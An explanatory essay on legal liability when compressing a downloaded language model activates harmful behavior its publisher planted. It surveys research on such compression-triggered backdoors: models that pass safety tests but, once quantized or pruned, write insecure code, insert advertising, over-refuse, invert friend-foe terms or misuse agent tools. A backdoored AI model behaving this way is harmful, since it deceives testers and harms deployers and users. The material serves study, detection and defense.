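# Who is responsible when compressing an AI model activates behavior its publisher hid in it

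## The published model, the compressed copy and the people between them

Many organizations give away AI models that anyone can download and run. The larger models need more memory than an ordinary computer has, so users routinely compress them first. Compression usually makes a model slightly less accurate and has no other visible effect. But researchers have shown that a publisher can build a model that passes its tests as published and misbehaves after someone compresses it.

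The published model contains planted behavior, which is harmful behavior that someone deliberately puts into a model so that it stays hidden until a later step activates it. Here the publisher wrongfully plants the behavior, and an innocent person activates it by compressing the model. If a third person then suffers harm, a court may have to decide who owes compensation, and companies, insurers and regulators will want to know the likely answer beforehand. The answer depends on product liability, the law of software supply chains and AI regulation, and it differs between the European Union and the United States.

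### Weights and rounding

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that multiplies and adds them. The weights determine what the model does. The publisher is whoever trains a model, or trains an existing one further (fine-tuning), and releases its weights. Most publishers store each weight in 16 bits. The published model is the weights in that form.

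A model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, needs 16 gigabytes for the weights alone. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, it needs 4 gigabytes. Actual memory use is somewhat higher because the computer also needs memory for the text it is processing. This difference in size determines which machines can run the model. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, give typical memory budgets for military equipment in the field: about 6 to 8 gigabytes for a handheld device, and 8 to 16 for a small computing module in a vehicle or drone. The published 16-gigabyte model is too large for the handheld device and would leave no working memory on most of the modules. The 4-bit version fits on both, and the same arithmetic applies to an office laptop.

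The step from 16 bits to 4 is quantization, which means rounding the weights so that each needs fewer bits. (Pruning, which deletes weights outright, is a different kind of compression.) In its simplest form the software picks a step size *s*, divides each weight *w* by it, rounds to the nearest whole number and multiplies back:

compressed weight = *s* × round(*w* / *s*)

With a step of 0.2, a weight of 0.32 becomes 1.6 after the division, rounds to 2, and becomes 0.4 when multiplied by the step. A weight of 0.48 becomes 2.4, which also rounds to 2 and ends as 0.4. Every weight between 0.3 and 0.5 becomes 0.4, so nobody can tell from the 0.4 what the original weight was.

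Suppose that two models have one weight each. Both multiply that weight by an input of 1, then write safe code if the result is below 0.35 and flawed code if it is above. As published, the model with the weight 0.32 writes safe code and the model with the weight 0.48 writes flawed code, so a tester would pass the first and reject the second. Compression changes both weights to 0.4. The two models are now identical, and both write flawed code. The tester was right to pass the first model, but that result held only for the published weights.

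Real models have billions of weights, and each can take any value within its own rounding interval without changing the compressed result. Dardini and colleagues conclude that a certificate for the published model does not extend to the rounded version. They call the problem a validation-deployment gap, meaning that the weights deployed are not the ones that were checked for safety.

Methods in use are more refined than the toy sum. Dardini and colleagues examine LLM.int8(), which rounds most weights to 8 bits, keeps the unusually large ones at 16 and roughly halves the memory. Another method, NF4, allows sixteen values, spaces them more closely near zero and cuts memory to about a quarter. Different methods turn the same published model into different files, so behavior that appears under one may be absent under another. But once the person compressing the model has chosen the method and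 settings, the rounding is mechanical, and the publisher's weights determine the content of the compressed copy, which is the file that runs.

### From publisher to deployer

A model's route normally begins when the publisher uploads it to a host, a platform such as Hugging Face that stores models and lets others download them. A user fetches the published model and feeds it to a compression tool. Such tools come from engine maintainers, the people or companies that develop software for compressing or running models; llama.cpp and vLLM are well-known examples. Some tools write the compressed copy to disk. Others round the weights afresh each time they load the model into memory, and then no separate file remains for anyone to examine after an accident. At the end of the route stands the deployer, who puts the model to use in an organization or a product. (In the EU AI Act the word has a narrower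 meaning: a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes.)

A re-uploader compresses someone else's model and publishes the compressed copy, often on the same host. Deployers who use that copy may never handle the original model.

| Party | What it can see | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The training, the published model, any planted behavior | The weights and their description; little after the download |
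| Host | The files and the accounts that upload them | Which files stay available, and with what checks and warnings |
| Engine maintainer | Its own software; usually none of the models that users run through it | The rounding methods, default settings and instructions |
| Re-uploader | The published model and the compressed copy | The method, and the name and description of the copy |
| Deployer | The compressed copy at work, and often the published model | Whether to compress, what to test, what the model may do |

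The dishonest publisher knows about the planted behavior but does not control the compression, which is done by users who are unaware of it. In the scenario that Dardini and colleagues analyze, the publisher cannot access anyone's systems after the download, alter the compression software or decide when or how users compress the model. A publisher who posts to a public host does not know which method a given user will pick and can therefore target only the common defaults. Someone closer to the deployer, such as a vendor who knows the customer's set-up, can target the exact method. So engine maintainers influence what a publisher can target when they choose default settings, whether or not they have thought about it.

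The deployer could test the compressed copy but usually has no particular reason to. According to Dardini and colleagues, the attack works when the security tests take place on the published model, the user then compresses it on their own hardware, and the damage looks like an ordinary weakness of the model. The last condition is easy to meet with a coding model, because all coding models make mistakes and a planted mistake need not look different from the rest.

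### A free coding model and two losses

An invented case helps distinguish the parties. In January 2027 a publisher releases a free coding model with 8 billion weights. The published model writes sound code, but the publisher has planted behavior that makes it insert subtle errors once it is compressed to 4 bits. An engineer at a software company downloads the model from a host, runs the company's usual tests, finds nothing wrong and compresses it to 4 bits with a free tool. Nobody tests the compressed copy. The company builds a coding assistant on it and offers the assistant to customers in the EU.

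A private customer asks the assistant for a script to sort twenty years of family photographs into folders. The script deletes them, and she has no backup. A business client, a limited company, runs code from the same assistant in its ordering system. The system rejects orders for two days, and the client loses the sales.

The customer's photographs are gone, but everyone along the route from publisher to customer has a truthful defense. The publisher can point out that the published model never harmed anybody and that a stranger altered it. The company did not write the flaw and tested what it downloaded. The host stored the file among many others, and the engine maintainer's software rounded numbers exactly as its documentation promised.

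### Fault, strict liability, causation and defect

A person is at fault if they did something wrong, either intentionally or through negligence, which is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person in the same position would have taken. The publisher in the example acted intentionally. It is harder to decide whether the company was negligent, because that depends on whether a careful company would have tested the compressed copy. The answer depends on how widely people in the trade knew of the risk and how much a second round of tests would have cost.

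Strict liability makes that inquiry unnecessary, because a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product however careful it was. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defends this principle in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, as the only adequate way to apportion the risks of modern technological production fairly. The principle matters for planted behavior because the publisher who hid it may be anonymous, penniless or out of reach abroad, and a claim based on the publisher's fault would then be worth little in practice. A strict claim can instead be brought against a company that sold the product, which can pay and can insure itself. The objection is that this company may itself be a victim of the deception.

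Causation is the link between an act or a defect and the damage. Lawyers usually start by asking whether the damage would have happened without the act in question. Here the damage required both acts, since compression would have been harmless if the publisher had not planted the behavior, and that behavior would have stayed dormant without compression. Because the test doesn't rank the two acts, much of the argument is about who could foresee the next step, who was in a position to check, and whether the person who compressed the model legally made a new product (a "substantial modification").

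Under Article 7 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a product is defective when it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A coding assistant is not defective merely because it is mediocre. In the example, at least two products could be defective: the published model and the company's assistant. The case is easier to make for the assistant, because it produced a script that wiped a customer's files. For the published model, a court would have to consider its reasonably foreseeable use, among other circumstances. If a publisher can expect users to compress a model, it is difficult to judge that model only by how it behaves uncompressed.

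The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, though Article 10 allows courts to presume some of this when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. American product liability uses the same concepts, but it is mostly state law, and the tests for a defect vary by state.

### The Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853, which replaces a 1985 directive, lets private individuals claim compensation for damage from defective products without proving fault. The main change relevant here is that software now counts as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. The European Parliament and Council name AI systems in the recitals and treat their providers as manufacturers. The Directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and this exception could protect some publishers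 of free models.

The photographs in the example are data that the customer did not use professionally, so the Directive covers their destruction. Its recitals give the example of files deleted from a hard drive and include the cost of restoring them. If she could retrieve the pictures from a back-up at no cost, she would not automatically have a material loss. The loss of their sentimental value is non-material, and she receives compensation for it only as far as her national law provides. For irreplaceable family pictures, that may well be the larger part of the claim.

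The business client cannot claim compensation under the Directive. Only natural persons can claim, and the Directive excludes both data used for professional purposes and pure economic loss, such as lost sales on their own. The client must rely on its contract with the company or on national fault rules. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. In late October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

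The Directive covers products placed on the market, or put into commercial use for the first time, on or after 9 December 2026. It originally applied to products placed on the market after that date, while the old directive continued to apply to those placed on the market before it, so neither covered a product launched on 9 December itself. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* closed this gap by changing the new Directive's wording to after 8 December.

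Older products stay under the 1985 directive permanently. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian software firms, notes that it was disputed under the old law whether software was a product at all, and that the new rules allow compensation for the loss of privately used data and remove a 500-euro deductible on property damage. If the company had launched its assistant in November 2026, the customer with the photographs would probably have had no product liability claim. Each product's own date determines which law applies, so if a model from November were used in an assistant from January, the old rules would apply to the publisher and the new ones to the company. The Directive's articles do not settle whether each later download of an unchanged model counts as placing it on the market again.

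A directive obliges member states to pass laws, and until they do, private parties generally cannot enforce it against one another. The deadline for this one is 9 December 2026, and many states seem likely to miss it. In late summer *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that three states had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had draft laws, seven were at an early stage and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, on 8 October. It applies from 9 December and covers apps, AI systems and damage to private data (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). In Austria, Januschewsky found on 4 December that the justice ministry's draft had been through consultation but no government bill had reached parliament. A customer in a late state would have to sue under the existing national law, which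 judges must read in line with the Directive as far as the national law's wording allows.

Even states that meet the Directive's deadline will have somewhat different laws. They generally may not make the rules stricter or milder, but the Directive leaves them some choices, including whether to allow the development-risk defense. Under this defense, a manufacturer escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Reed Smith reports that Germany retains the defense and Finland continues to refuse it. A company that had unknowingly compressed a model with planted behavior would probably try this defense.

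### The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, instead places duties on those who develop and use AI. Authorities enforce these duties with fines, and the Act gives an injured person no claim for damages. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk, from banned practices down to systems with minimal or no risk. High-risk uses include exam scoring, sorting job applications and credit scoring, but an ordinary coding assistant would not normally be among them. The separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, are more relevant to the example. According to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), these providers must document certain information and supply it to authorities or to the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright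 policy and publish a summary of their training content.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, but the EU changed several of the dates in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes the changes to late technical standards and late preparations in the member states, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The general application date remained 2 August 2026, when the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, lists the remaining dates in its *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). General-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, and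 those for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as machinery, start on 2 August 2028.

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", which include hardware and software. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers who learn of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). They must then send a final report within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. Most other duties, including those on secure design, start on 11 December 2027 under the regulation as the EU adopted it in 2024.

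Neither regulation entitles the customer to compensation for her photographs, but both can help her case. Under Article 10 of the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. This presumption is still of limited use against an assistant launched in January 2027, because the Cyber Resilience Act's design requirements will not bind its maker until December 2027.

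## What experiments show about behavior that compression activates

By January 2027, researchers will have been publishing experiments for more than five years on models that pass tests and then misbehave because of compression. That counts against an argument the software company in the example could make, that nobody could have expected this. The researchers' measurements also help determine whether a publisher could have caused such behavior by accident and what a careful tester would have noticed.

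### Image classifiers in 2021

The early experiments used image classifiers, models that sort pictures into categories. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues, 2021) used, among other datasets, one with ten categories, where random guessing is right 10% of the time. One manipulated model classified 93.2% of the test pictures correctly in its published form and 10.0% after compression to 8 bits. An unmanipulated model of the same design scored 93.6% in both forms. In another test, compression cut accuracy on one chosen category from 98.9% to zero, while accuracy on the other nine rose slightly.

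Hong and colleagues added random noise to the weights of 40 ordinary models of an older design. Compression then lowered those models' accuracy by 0 to 13 points, compared with 83 points for the manipulated model. A drop as large as 83 points is almost certainly the result of deliberate training, but the publisher may not have done that training. When the researchers retrained only the last layer of a manipulated model for a new task, the effect remained, so a publisher who builds on someone else's model in this way could pass on the behavior unknowingly. Retraining the whole model was the only countermeasure that worked consistently.

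Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, used compression tools made for real products, Google's TensorFlow Lite and a test version of Facebook's PyTorch Mobile. Their planted behavior needed both compression and a trigger, which was a particular mark in the picture. The mark had no effect in the published models, but in the compressed copies it produced the attacker's chosen answer close to 100% of the time. Four detection programs found nothing wrong with the published models, and two of them also missed the behavior in the compressed copies.

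The risk has therefore been public since August 2021 at the latest, when this paper first appeared online. Ma and colleagues also reported the attack to the TensorFlow Lite team, though they do not say when. The team confirmed that no adjustment of its software would prevent the attack, because the weakness lies in rounding a finished model and not in Google's way of doing it. The attack therefore does not depend on an ordinary programming error in the tool, but after the report at least one engine maintainer could no longer claim to be unaware of the risk.

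### Language models in 2024 and 2025

In 2024, Egashira, Vero and colleagues reported in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* that the effect seen in image-recognition models also occurs in language models. They had coding models complete short programs and used an automatic scanner to measure the share of completions without security flaws. The original version of one model, with 3 billion weights, scored 70.5%. The manipulated version scored 82.6% as published and 2.8% after compression to 8 bits. In other tests, the compressed models mentioned McDonald's in up to 74.7% of their answers, or refused up to 39.1% of harmless requests. Both rates were below 1% before compression.

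A buyer who compared the published models on security would have preferred the manipulated one. Careful testing before compression would thus have made the bad choice more likely, and a deployer can fairly point this out. When Egashira and colleagues left out the part of the training aimed at compression, the gap between the published model and its compressed copies disappeared. Such a gap is therefore evidence of intent, since a publisher who merely trained on poor data would be expected to release a model that is bad both before and after compression.

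Many users don't compress models themselves but download a GGUF file, which a re-uploader has usually made from the published model. GGUF is the format used by llama.cpp and by Ollama, a popular program for running models at home. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) report in *Mind the Gap* that over 70,000 GGUF models have been shared, with over 100 million downloads in total. They tested three models in nine GGUF formats, from 2 to 6 bits per weight. In the largest model, which has 8 billion weights, behavior differed between the published and compressed versions by up to 88.7 percentage points for insecure code, 85.0 for inserted content and 30.1 for refusals.

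These gaps are the largest across formats, and the effect varied by format. The scanner passed all of the code from the published coding model, but only 11.3% to 44.4% of the code from its compressed copies. Still, one manipulated model misbehaved in all nine formats, so its publisher would not have needed to know which file a re-uploader would make or a user would pick. That weakens any argument that the harm was an accident of one user's settings.

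The GGUF route also changes who could have caught the problem. A re-uploader compresses the model and activates the hidden behavior, so the deployer receives a file that already misbehaves. If the deployer tests its download, it tests the compressed copy. The engineer in the example tested the published model before compressing it, when testing is least likely to reveal the behavior.

In late 2025 the same research group studied pruning, which deletes some of a model's weights. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) manipulated five models and pruned them with the three methods built into vLLM. In the worst cases, pruning raised compliance with harmful requests from 9.3% to 95.7%, refusal of harmless requests from 2.1% to 98.7%, and the share of answers with the chosen brand name inserted from 0.1% to 99.5%.

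Pruning also damaged the control models, which nobody had manipulated. One of them complied with 7.7% of harmful requests before pruning and 29.0% after pruning at one of the harsher settings. A moderate loss of safety after compression is therefore weak evidence that someone hid the behavior on purpose. Frequent use of a brand name is stronger evidence, because the name appeared in at most 0.1% of answers from the three unmanipulated models for which the researchers give their main results, pruned or not. Anyone trying to prove intent should compare the suspect model with an ordinary one compressed in the same way.

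### When the result depends on the method

In an August 2026 study, Dardini and colleagues tested two models that translate English military messages into Ukrainian. The planted behavior swapped friend and foe, so an instruction to hold fire because a target was allied would call the target an enemy in translation. In their published form, neither model made such a swap on 1,000 test messages. After compression, one model inverted 56% of the friend-or-foe terms at 8 bits and 82% in the 4-bit format NF4. The other inverted 83.32% at 8 bits and 85.02% in NF4.

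In a further experiment, the researchers manipulated the models to target only the 8-bit method and then compressed them by other methods. The first model inverted 84% of the terms at 8 bits, 46% under NF4 and 5% under two other 4-bit methods. The second model's rate fell from 86% at 8 bits to around 6% under all three 4-bit methods. Two companies could therefore download the same file, compress it to the same size and get very different results. If one of them is unharmed, that does not prove the model is sound. Nor did the harmed company make a worse choice by any standard it could have applied at the time. Behavior that appears under one common method and almost nowhere else also suggests which users the publisher meant to target.

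The evidence is limited because the researchers ran each experiment only once, on models with roughly 1 billion weights and with computer-generated messages, which may make the swap easier to teach than real messages would. The manipulation also lowered the published translation models' scores on a standard quality measure by 5 to 6 points, so a buyer with strict acceptance limits might have rejected them before compressing them.

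### Agents and add-on files

In the experiments so far, a person could in principle read the output before acting on it. Agents, which are models that operate other software, can act without that check. In September 2026, Liu and Yan tested six agent models with up to 9 billion weights in *AGENTQ*. The planted behaviors made an agent call the wrong tool, pass on a value chosen by the attacker or insert advertising. These behaviors never appeared in tests of the published models, but they appeared in 76 to 100% of cases in the compressed copies, counting the most effective format for each test. In one demonstration, the researchers ran the same stored file on two servers that differed only in their compression setting. The model behaved normally on the server without compression and misbehaved on every attempt on the server running it at 4 bits.

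Besides compression, these behaviors required a trigger in the input, like the marked pictures of 2021. This is good evidence of intent, because somebody had to choose the trigger and the action that follows it. It also makes the behaviors harder to find by testing, because testers would have to guess the trigger.

A model's publisher may have played no part in the behavior that compression activates. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (November 2026), Li, Zhu and colleagues left reputable base models untouched and manipulated only the adapters, small add-on files that specialize a model for one task. The tasks were moderating content, judging financial news and choosing which software function to call. With the uncompressed base model, the manipulated adapters gave the attacker's chosen decision on at most 7.33% of the targeted inputs, the same rate as the unmanipulated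 moderation adapter. Once the base model was in one of five 4-bit formats, the rate was between 47.67% and 100%. It was often lower, in one case about 25%, under settings that the researchers had not prepared for.

In such a case, the intent belongs to the adapter's author, who has the same role as the publisher in the example. The company behind the base model released sound weights, and the deployer compressed them in the usual way. A claimant who sues the best-known name on the product would be suing the wrong party. Inspecting the adapter file would not have helped much, because its overall weight statistics stayed close to those of the original.

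### What a tester could have found

Dardini and colleagues conclude that testing the exact compressed copy would have exposed the behavior in every one of their experiments. This is a strong point against anyone who tested only the published model, but it assumes that the test looks for the hidden behavior. A company that tested only its compressed model's general ability would have seen little sign of a problem. One of the 4-bit GGUF copies scored 64.8% on a broad knowledge test, against 65.6% for the published model, but only 36.1% of the code it wrote passed the security scanner.

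Where the behavior appears on ordinary inputs, even a small test has a good chance. If it shows up in a share *p* of outputs, the probability that *n* independent prompts all miss it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model refuses 30% of harmless requests, a test of ten harmless prompts will miss the problem about 3% of the time. That estimate assumes the tester can recognize bad output. Refusals are easy to recognize, but detecting insecure code takes a scanner or an expert. If the behavior depends on a trigger, it almost never appears on ordinary inputs, and a thousand ordinary prompts may reveal nothing. A deployer who skipped the test could then argue that it would have made no difference, and that argument might succeed for the kind of behavior Liu and Yan studied.

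In the most systematic test in this literature, Li and colleagues give the same questions, with known correct answers, to the uncompressed and compressed versions and count the decisions that were acceptable before compression and wrong afterwards. They test each type of decision separately, with 60 questions per type, because an average can hide a failure confined to one type. If the share of new errors in any type exceeds a limit set in advance, the adapter fails the audit. The audit rejected the manipulated adapters in 99 to 100% of trials. It wrongly rejected ordinary adapters in at most 4% of trials, and in most settings it never did so.

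So a deployer could catch the attack without knowing about it, as long as it knew which decisions mattered in its own product and what the right answers were. But the limits in these trials were loose, at 12.5% new errors for moderation and 50% for the other two tasks, so a behavior that affected one decision in twenty would have passed. The researchers tried the audit only on their own attack, and a deployer has to repeat the audit whenever the compression settings change.

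### Repairing a compressed model

Some countermeasures work without detecting anything. The simplest is to add a little random noise to the published weights before compressing them, which disrupts the precise arrangement of weights that the planted behavior depends on. Ma and colleagues had already recommended this for image classifiers. In the 2024 experiments, the right amount of noise raised the share of one compressed model's code that was secure from 18.5% to 97.5%, with no visible loss of coding ability. A tenth of that amount raised it to only 32.6%, and ten times as much ruined the model's coding ability. The 2025 GGUF experiments showed that the right amount differs from model to model. A deployer who suspects nothing has no attack to test noise levels against, so it is hard to blame them for not adding noise.

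Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, proposed a repair in November 2026 that avoids this difficulty. A language model works through a long series of calculations, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. For each of them, ReQOR feeds the same input to the published and the compressed version and records how the results differ. Fifty harmless prompts are enough to find the main directions in which they differ. The method then adds a correction to the compressed model:

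repaired output = compressed output + *P* × (published output − compressed output)

*P* is a filter that keeps only the chosen directions. A large correction keeps all the directions that the prompts revealed, and a small one keeps the 32 strongest.

Seo and colleagues tested the repair on four models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights, against three published types of attack, three planted behaviors and three compression formats. In most combinations, the large correction reduced the planted behavior to below 4% of outputs. One compressed model complied with 91% of harmful requests before the repair and about 1% after it. The worst remaining case was a small model that still refused 11% of harmless requests, down from 40%. Repaired models scored 0.89 to 3.20 points higher than unrepaired copies on a general-knowledge test. The repair did no harm to models without planted behavior, so a cautious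 deployer could apply it routinely.

They also tried a newer attack of a different type, which most of the rival defenses in their comparison failed to stop:

| Defense | Outputs with the planted behavior | General-knowledge score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.17% | 63.40% |
| Random noise | 58.67% | 62.02% |
| QVec | 65.58% | 62.25% |
| QuantGuard | 69.42% | 63.29% |
| ReQOR, small correction | 6.92% | 63.58% |
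| ReQOR, large correction | 0.33% | 63.95% |

ReQOR's developers produced these figures and ran the competing methods themselves. On the older attacks, noise and QuantGuard did about as well as ReQOR in most settings.

The large correction nearly defeats the purpose of compression because it raised the average memory requirement from 2.81 to 4.90 gibibytes. The same models need 9.74 at 32 bits and so about 4.87 at 16, the size of an ordinary published model. The small correction needs only 2.90. Both versions require the published model as a reference, so a deployer who has only a re-uploader's file must first obtain the original. The main tests did not cover the GGUF formats. The researchers also did not test an attacker who knows about ReQOR and hides the difference on harmless prompts, which they name as an open problem. In January 2027 the method will be about two months old, and a court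 would probably not expect a software company to have adopted it. It may expect more of a company that compresses a model in 2029.

### Laboratory demonstrations and public knowledge

In all the laboratory studies named here, the researchers themselves manipulated the models, compressed them with ordinary tools and counted the results. This proves that the harm is possible but does not show how often publishers attempt it, and Dardini and colleagues say they did not measure this. Li and colleagues cite a survey of public model hubs that found malicious files among hundreds of thousands of models, but that survey looked at harmful program code inside the files, which is a different problem from weights that change their effect when rounded.

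The experiments come close to the case of the free coding model. That model has 8 billion weights, and researchers have activated insecure code by compressing a model of exactly that size to 4 bits. The largest models tested have about 9 billion weights, and it is less clear whether the results hold for much larger ones. In 2024, Egashira and colleagues lacked the computing power to test a model with 70 billion weights.

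When someone should have known about the risk depends on their work. Specialists in compression could read about it from 2021. It is fairer to expect people who deploy language models to have known from 2024, and those who rely on GGUF files or pruning from 2025. In their 2024 paper, Egashira and colleagues advised users to evaluate compressed models before putting them into production, and advised hosts to check how uploaded models behave once compressed. They added that the popular platforms did no thorough evaluation of this kind at the time.

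These dates make the development-risk defense difficult for a product launched in January 2027, because researchers had shown by 2024 that testing the compressed copy could reveal that it wrote flawed code in response to ordinary requests. Negligence is a separate question, because an ordinary software company may not hear of a conference paper until years after it is published. A claimant would do better to show that the warning had reached the software industry, for instance through the documentation of the tool the engineer used.

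## Establishing what happened and proving it

Published experiments make it plausible that compression activated the behavior that deleted the customer's photographs, but they do not prove that it did so. When she complains, the evidence is a script and an empty folder. The cause could be the published weights, the compression tool or a file that someone swapped along the way. Rounding the weights could also have degraded a small model so much that it made a mistake.

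### Preserving the files and the software

The company should first stop all automatic updates and deletions. It should then copy the published model as downloaded, the compressed copy that ran, any adapters, and the small files that come with the weights, such as the chat template, which marks where the user's words begin and end. If the engine rounds the weights each time it starts, the company has to keep the engine and its settings instead of a compressed copy. It also needs the log of the customer's session, including her exact request, the answer, and the settings used to generate it. Her request may contain a trigger that no tester would have guessed, so the investigator should rerun it early.

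Investigators can often reproduce a model's answers exactly. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) ran 15 models on a second machine with the same software build and the same type of graphics card, and all 225 answers matched to the last character. On a different type of chip, the faulty models still failed but produced different text, so the record should include the hardware too.

The company should keep the installed compression program itself, not just its version number, because different builds of the same version can produce different files. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) built the same release of llama.cpp for two common types of processor and compressed the same weights with both builds. The resulting files differed in three of four formats. Some builds merge a multiplication and an addition into one operation and round once, while others round twice.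 When two step sizes are nearly tied, this difference can change which one the tool chooses. A single program on a single machine produced the same file in all ten repetitions of each of 16 set-ups.

The investigator next computes a fingerprint, or hash, of each file. This is a short code calculated from the file's whole content, and changing a single bit of the file changes the code. If the company's download has the same fingerprint as the file on the host and as copies that other users downloaded earlier, then everyone received the same weights. Different fingerprints don't prove that the weights differ, because two files can hold identical weights and differ only in a label. Patodiya found one compressed model under four names from different uploaders. Three of the files had the same fingerprint, but he could identify the fourth only by comparing the weights themselves.

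### Repeating the compression

The investigator now compresses the published model again, first with the company's saved program and then with a copy of the tool from an independent source. If both runs reproduce the compressed copy exactly, the company's copy of the tool did what the official one does. The match also ties the compressed copy to the published weights, which a claim against the publisher requires. It does not show that those weights are harmless, because an unaltered tool also reproduces planted behavior. Liu and Tsai expressly exclude such models from what their method can detect.

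This step is much harder when the deployer used a re-uploader's file. Liu and Tsai tried to re-create eight compressed files from four popular repositories, using only what the re-uploader had disclosed, and succeeded with one. The disclosures left out the compiler setting that caused the rounding difference and, for some models, the exact number format of each group of weights. Once the researchers supplied both, they re-created seven of the eight files on one type of processor and five on the other. The remaining file came from an older release and matched none of the six builds they tried.

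The investigator also needs the original file of calibration data, and perhaps only the re-uploader has it. This file holds statistics that the re-uploader gathers by running the model on sample text, so that the compression tool can round the most influential weights more carefully. Liu and Tsai recomputed the statistics from the same text for one model, and none of the 186 entries matched the originals. Compressing with the recomputed statistics changed 141 of the model's 335 groups of weights.

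A failed match is therefore poor evidence of tampering. The size of the differences helps a little in telling tampering from harmless build differences. The harmless differences changed about 0.2% of the weights in one model, and only slightly, while random tampering changed each affected weight by roughly twenty times as much. But Liu and Tsai also made a small, targeted edit that changed the model's answer, and they couldn't detect it with any of their statistics.

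### Three runs of 200 prompts

Suppose the repeated compression matches. In this hypothetical test, the investigator then gives the same 200 coding prompts to three models under identical settings and uses a scanner to count the insecure answers. The clean model is the base model that the publisher says it started from. The investigator has downloaded it from its original developer and compressed it in the same way.

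| Model | Insecure answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published model | 6 of 200 | 3% |
| Compressed copy | 150 of 200 | 75% |
| Clean base model, compressed | 8 of 200 | 4% |

The gap between the first two rows is 72 percentage points. For two shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, each from *n* prompts, the standard error of the difference is

√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* )

The standard error here is 3.3 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 6.5 points either way. Chance cannot explain the gap, but it could easily explain the one-point difference between the published model and the compressed clean model.

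The models in the second and third rows went through the same compression tool with the same settings, and differed only in their original weights. So the cause was in the published weights, even though the published model behaved well. The harm required compression, but compressing an ordinary model does not produce it.

The figures also help estimate the likely cause of a single incident. If a clean model would have given about 8 insecure answers anyway, then about 142 of the 150, or 95%, are due to the difference in weights. That percentage applies to the customer's loss only if the test counted errors like the one that harmed her. A scanner for security flaws may miss a script that deletes files, so the investigator should add file-handling prompts and run the customer's request many times on all three models.

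A second line of evidence requires no list of bad answers. Seo and colleagues compared models' internal calculations on harmless prompts before and after compression. Compression shifts these calculations somewhat in every model, but the shifts were larger in manipulated models than in clean ones and more concentrated in a few directions. This method also needs a clean model for comparison.

None of this shows who planted the behavior or why. The three numbers would be the same whether the publisher's management ordered it, one employee did it secretly, or a stranger uploaded the weights through a stolen account. To prove intent, a claimant would look for training records, earlier versions of the weights, and someone who gained from the behavior.

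### Testing the rival explanations

A defendant will offer other causes, and each has its own test.

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss of quality | Compress a clean model of the same design and size with the same recipe | The clean model fails about as often |
| Tampered compression tool | Compress the published model with an independent copy of the tool | The harm disappears |
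| Swapped file | Compare fingerprints with the publisher's and host's records | The fingerprints differ, and so do the weights |
| Tainted starting model | Compress the model that the publisher actually built on | That model already misbehaves |
| Hijacked account | Compare the hosted file with the publisher's own archive; check logins and uploads | The archived weights are clean, and a stranger uploaded the others |

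Compression alone can severely reduce a model's quality. Patodiya tested 305 models in the official library of Ollama, 291 of them compressed, and found seven compressed ones that failed almost completely at writing code. Patodiya rebuilt five of them from the original weights and got identical compressed weights each time, so nobody had corrupted those files. The compression recipe didn't suit the models. Adding calibration data raised the score of one model with 3 billion weights, at one compression level, from 0 to as many as 113 of 164 tasks. The same recipe without calibration had left a sibling with 1.5 billion weights working, so a clean model of another size is a poor comparison.

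An earlier version of Patodiya's study wrongly concluded that the conversions were defective because it compared the failing files with those of another distributor, which had used calibration data. The conclusion no longer held once the comparison copies followed the same recipe. A missing chat template can also make a model look bad. Two files that solved 5 and 6 of 15 tasks solved 13 and 15 with the right template.

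The way a model fails also helps distinguish accidental damage from planted behavior. Patodiya's broken models produced strings of unrelated words, or a function with a header but no body. Planted flaws would more likely appear in fluent code that runs.

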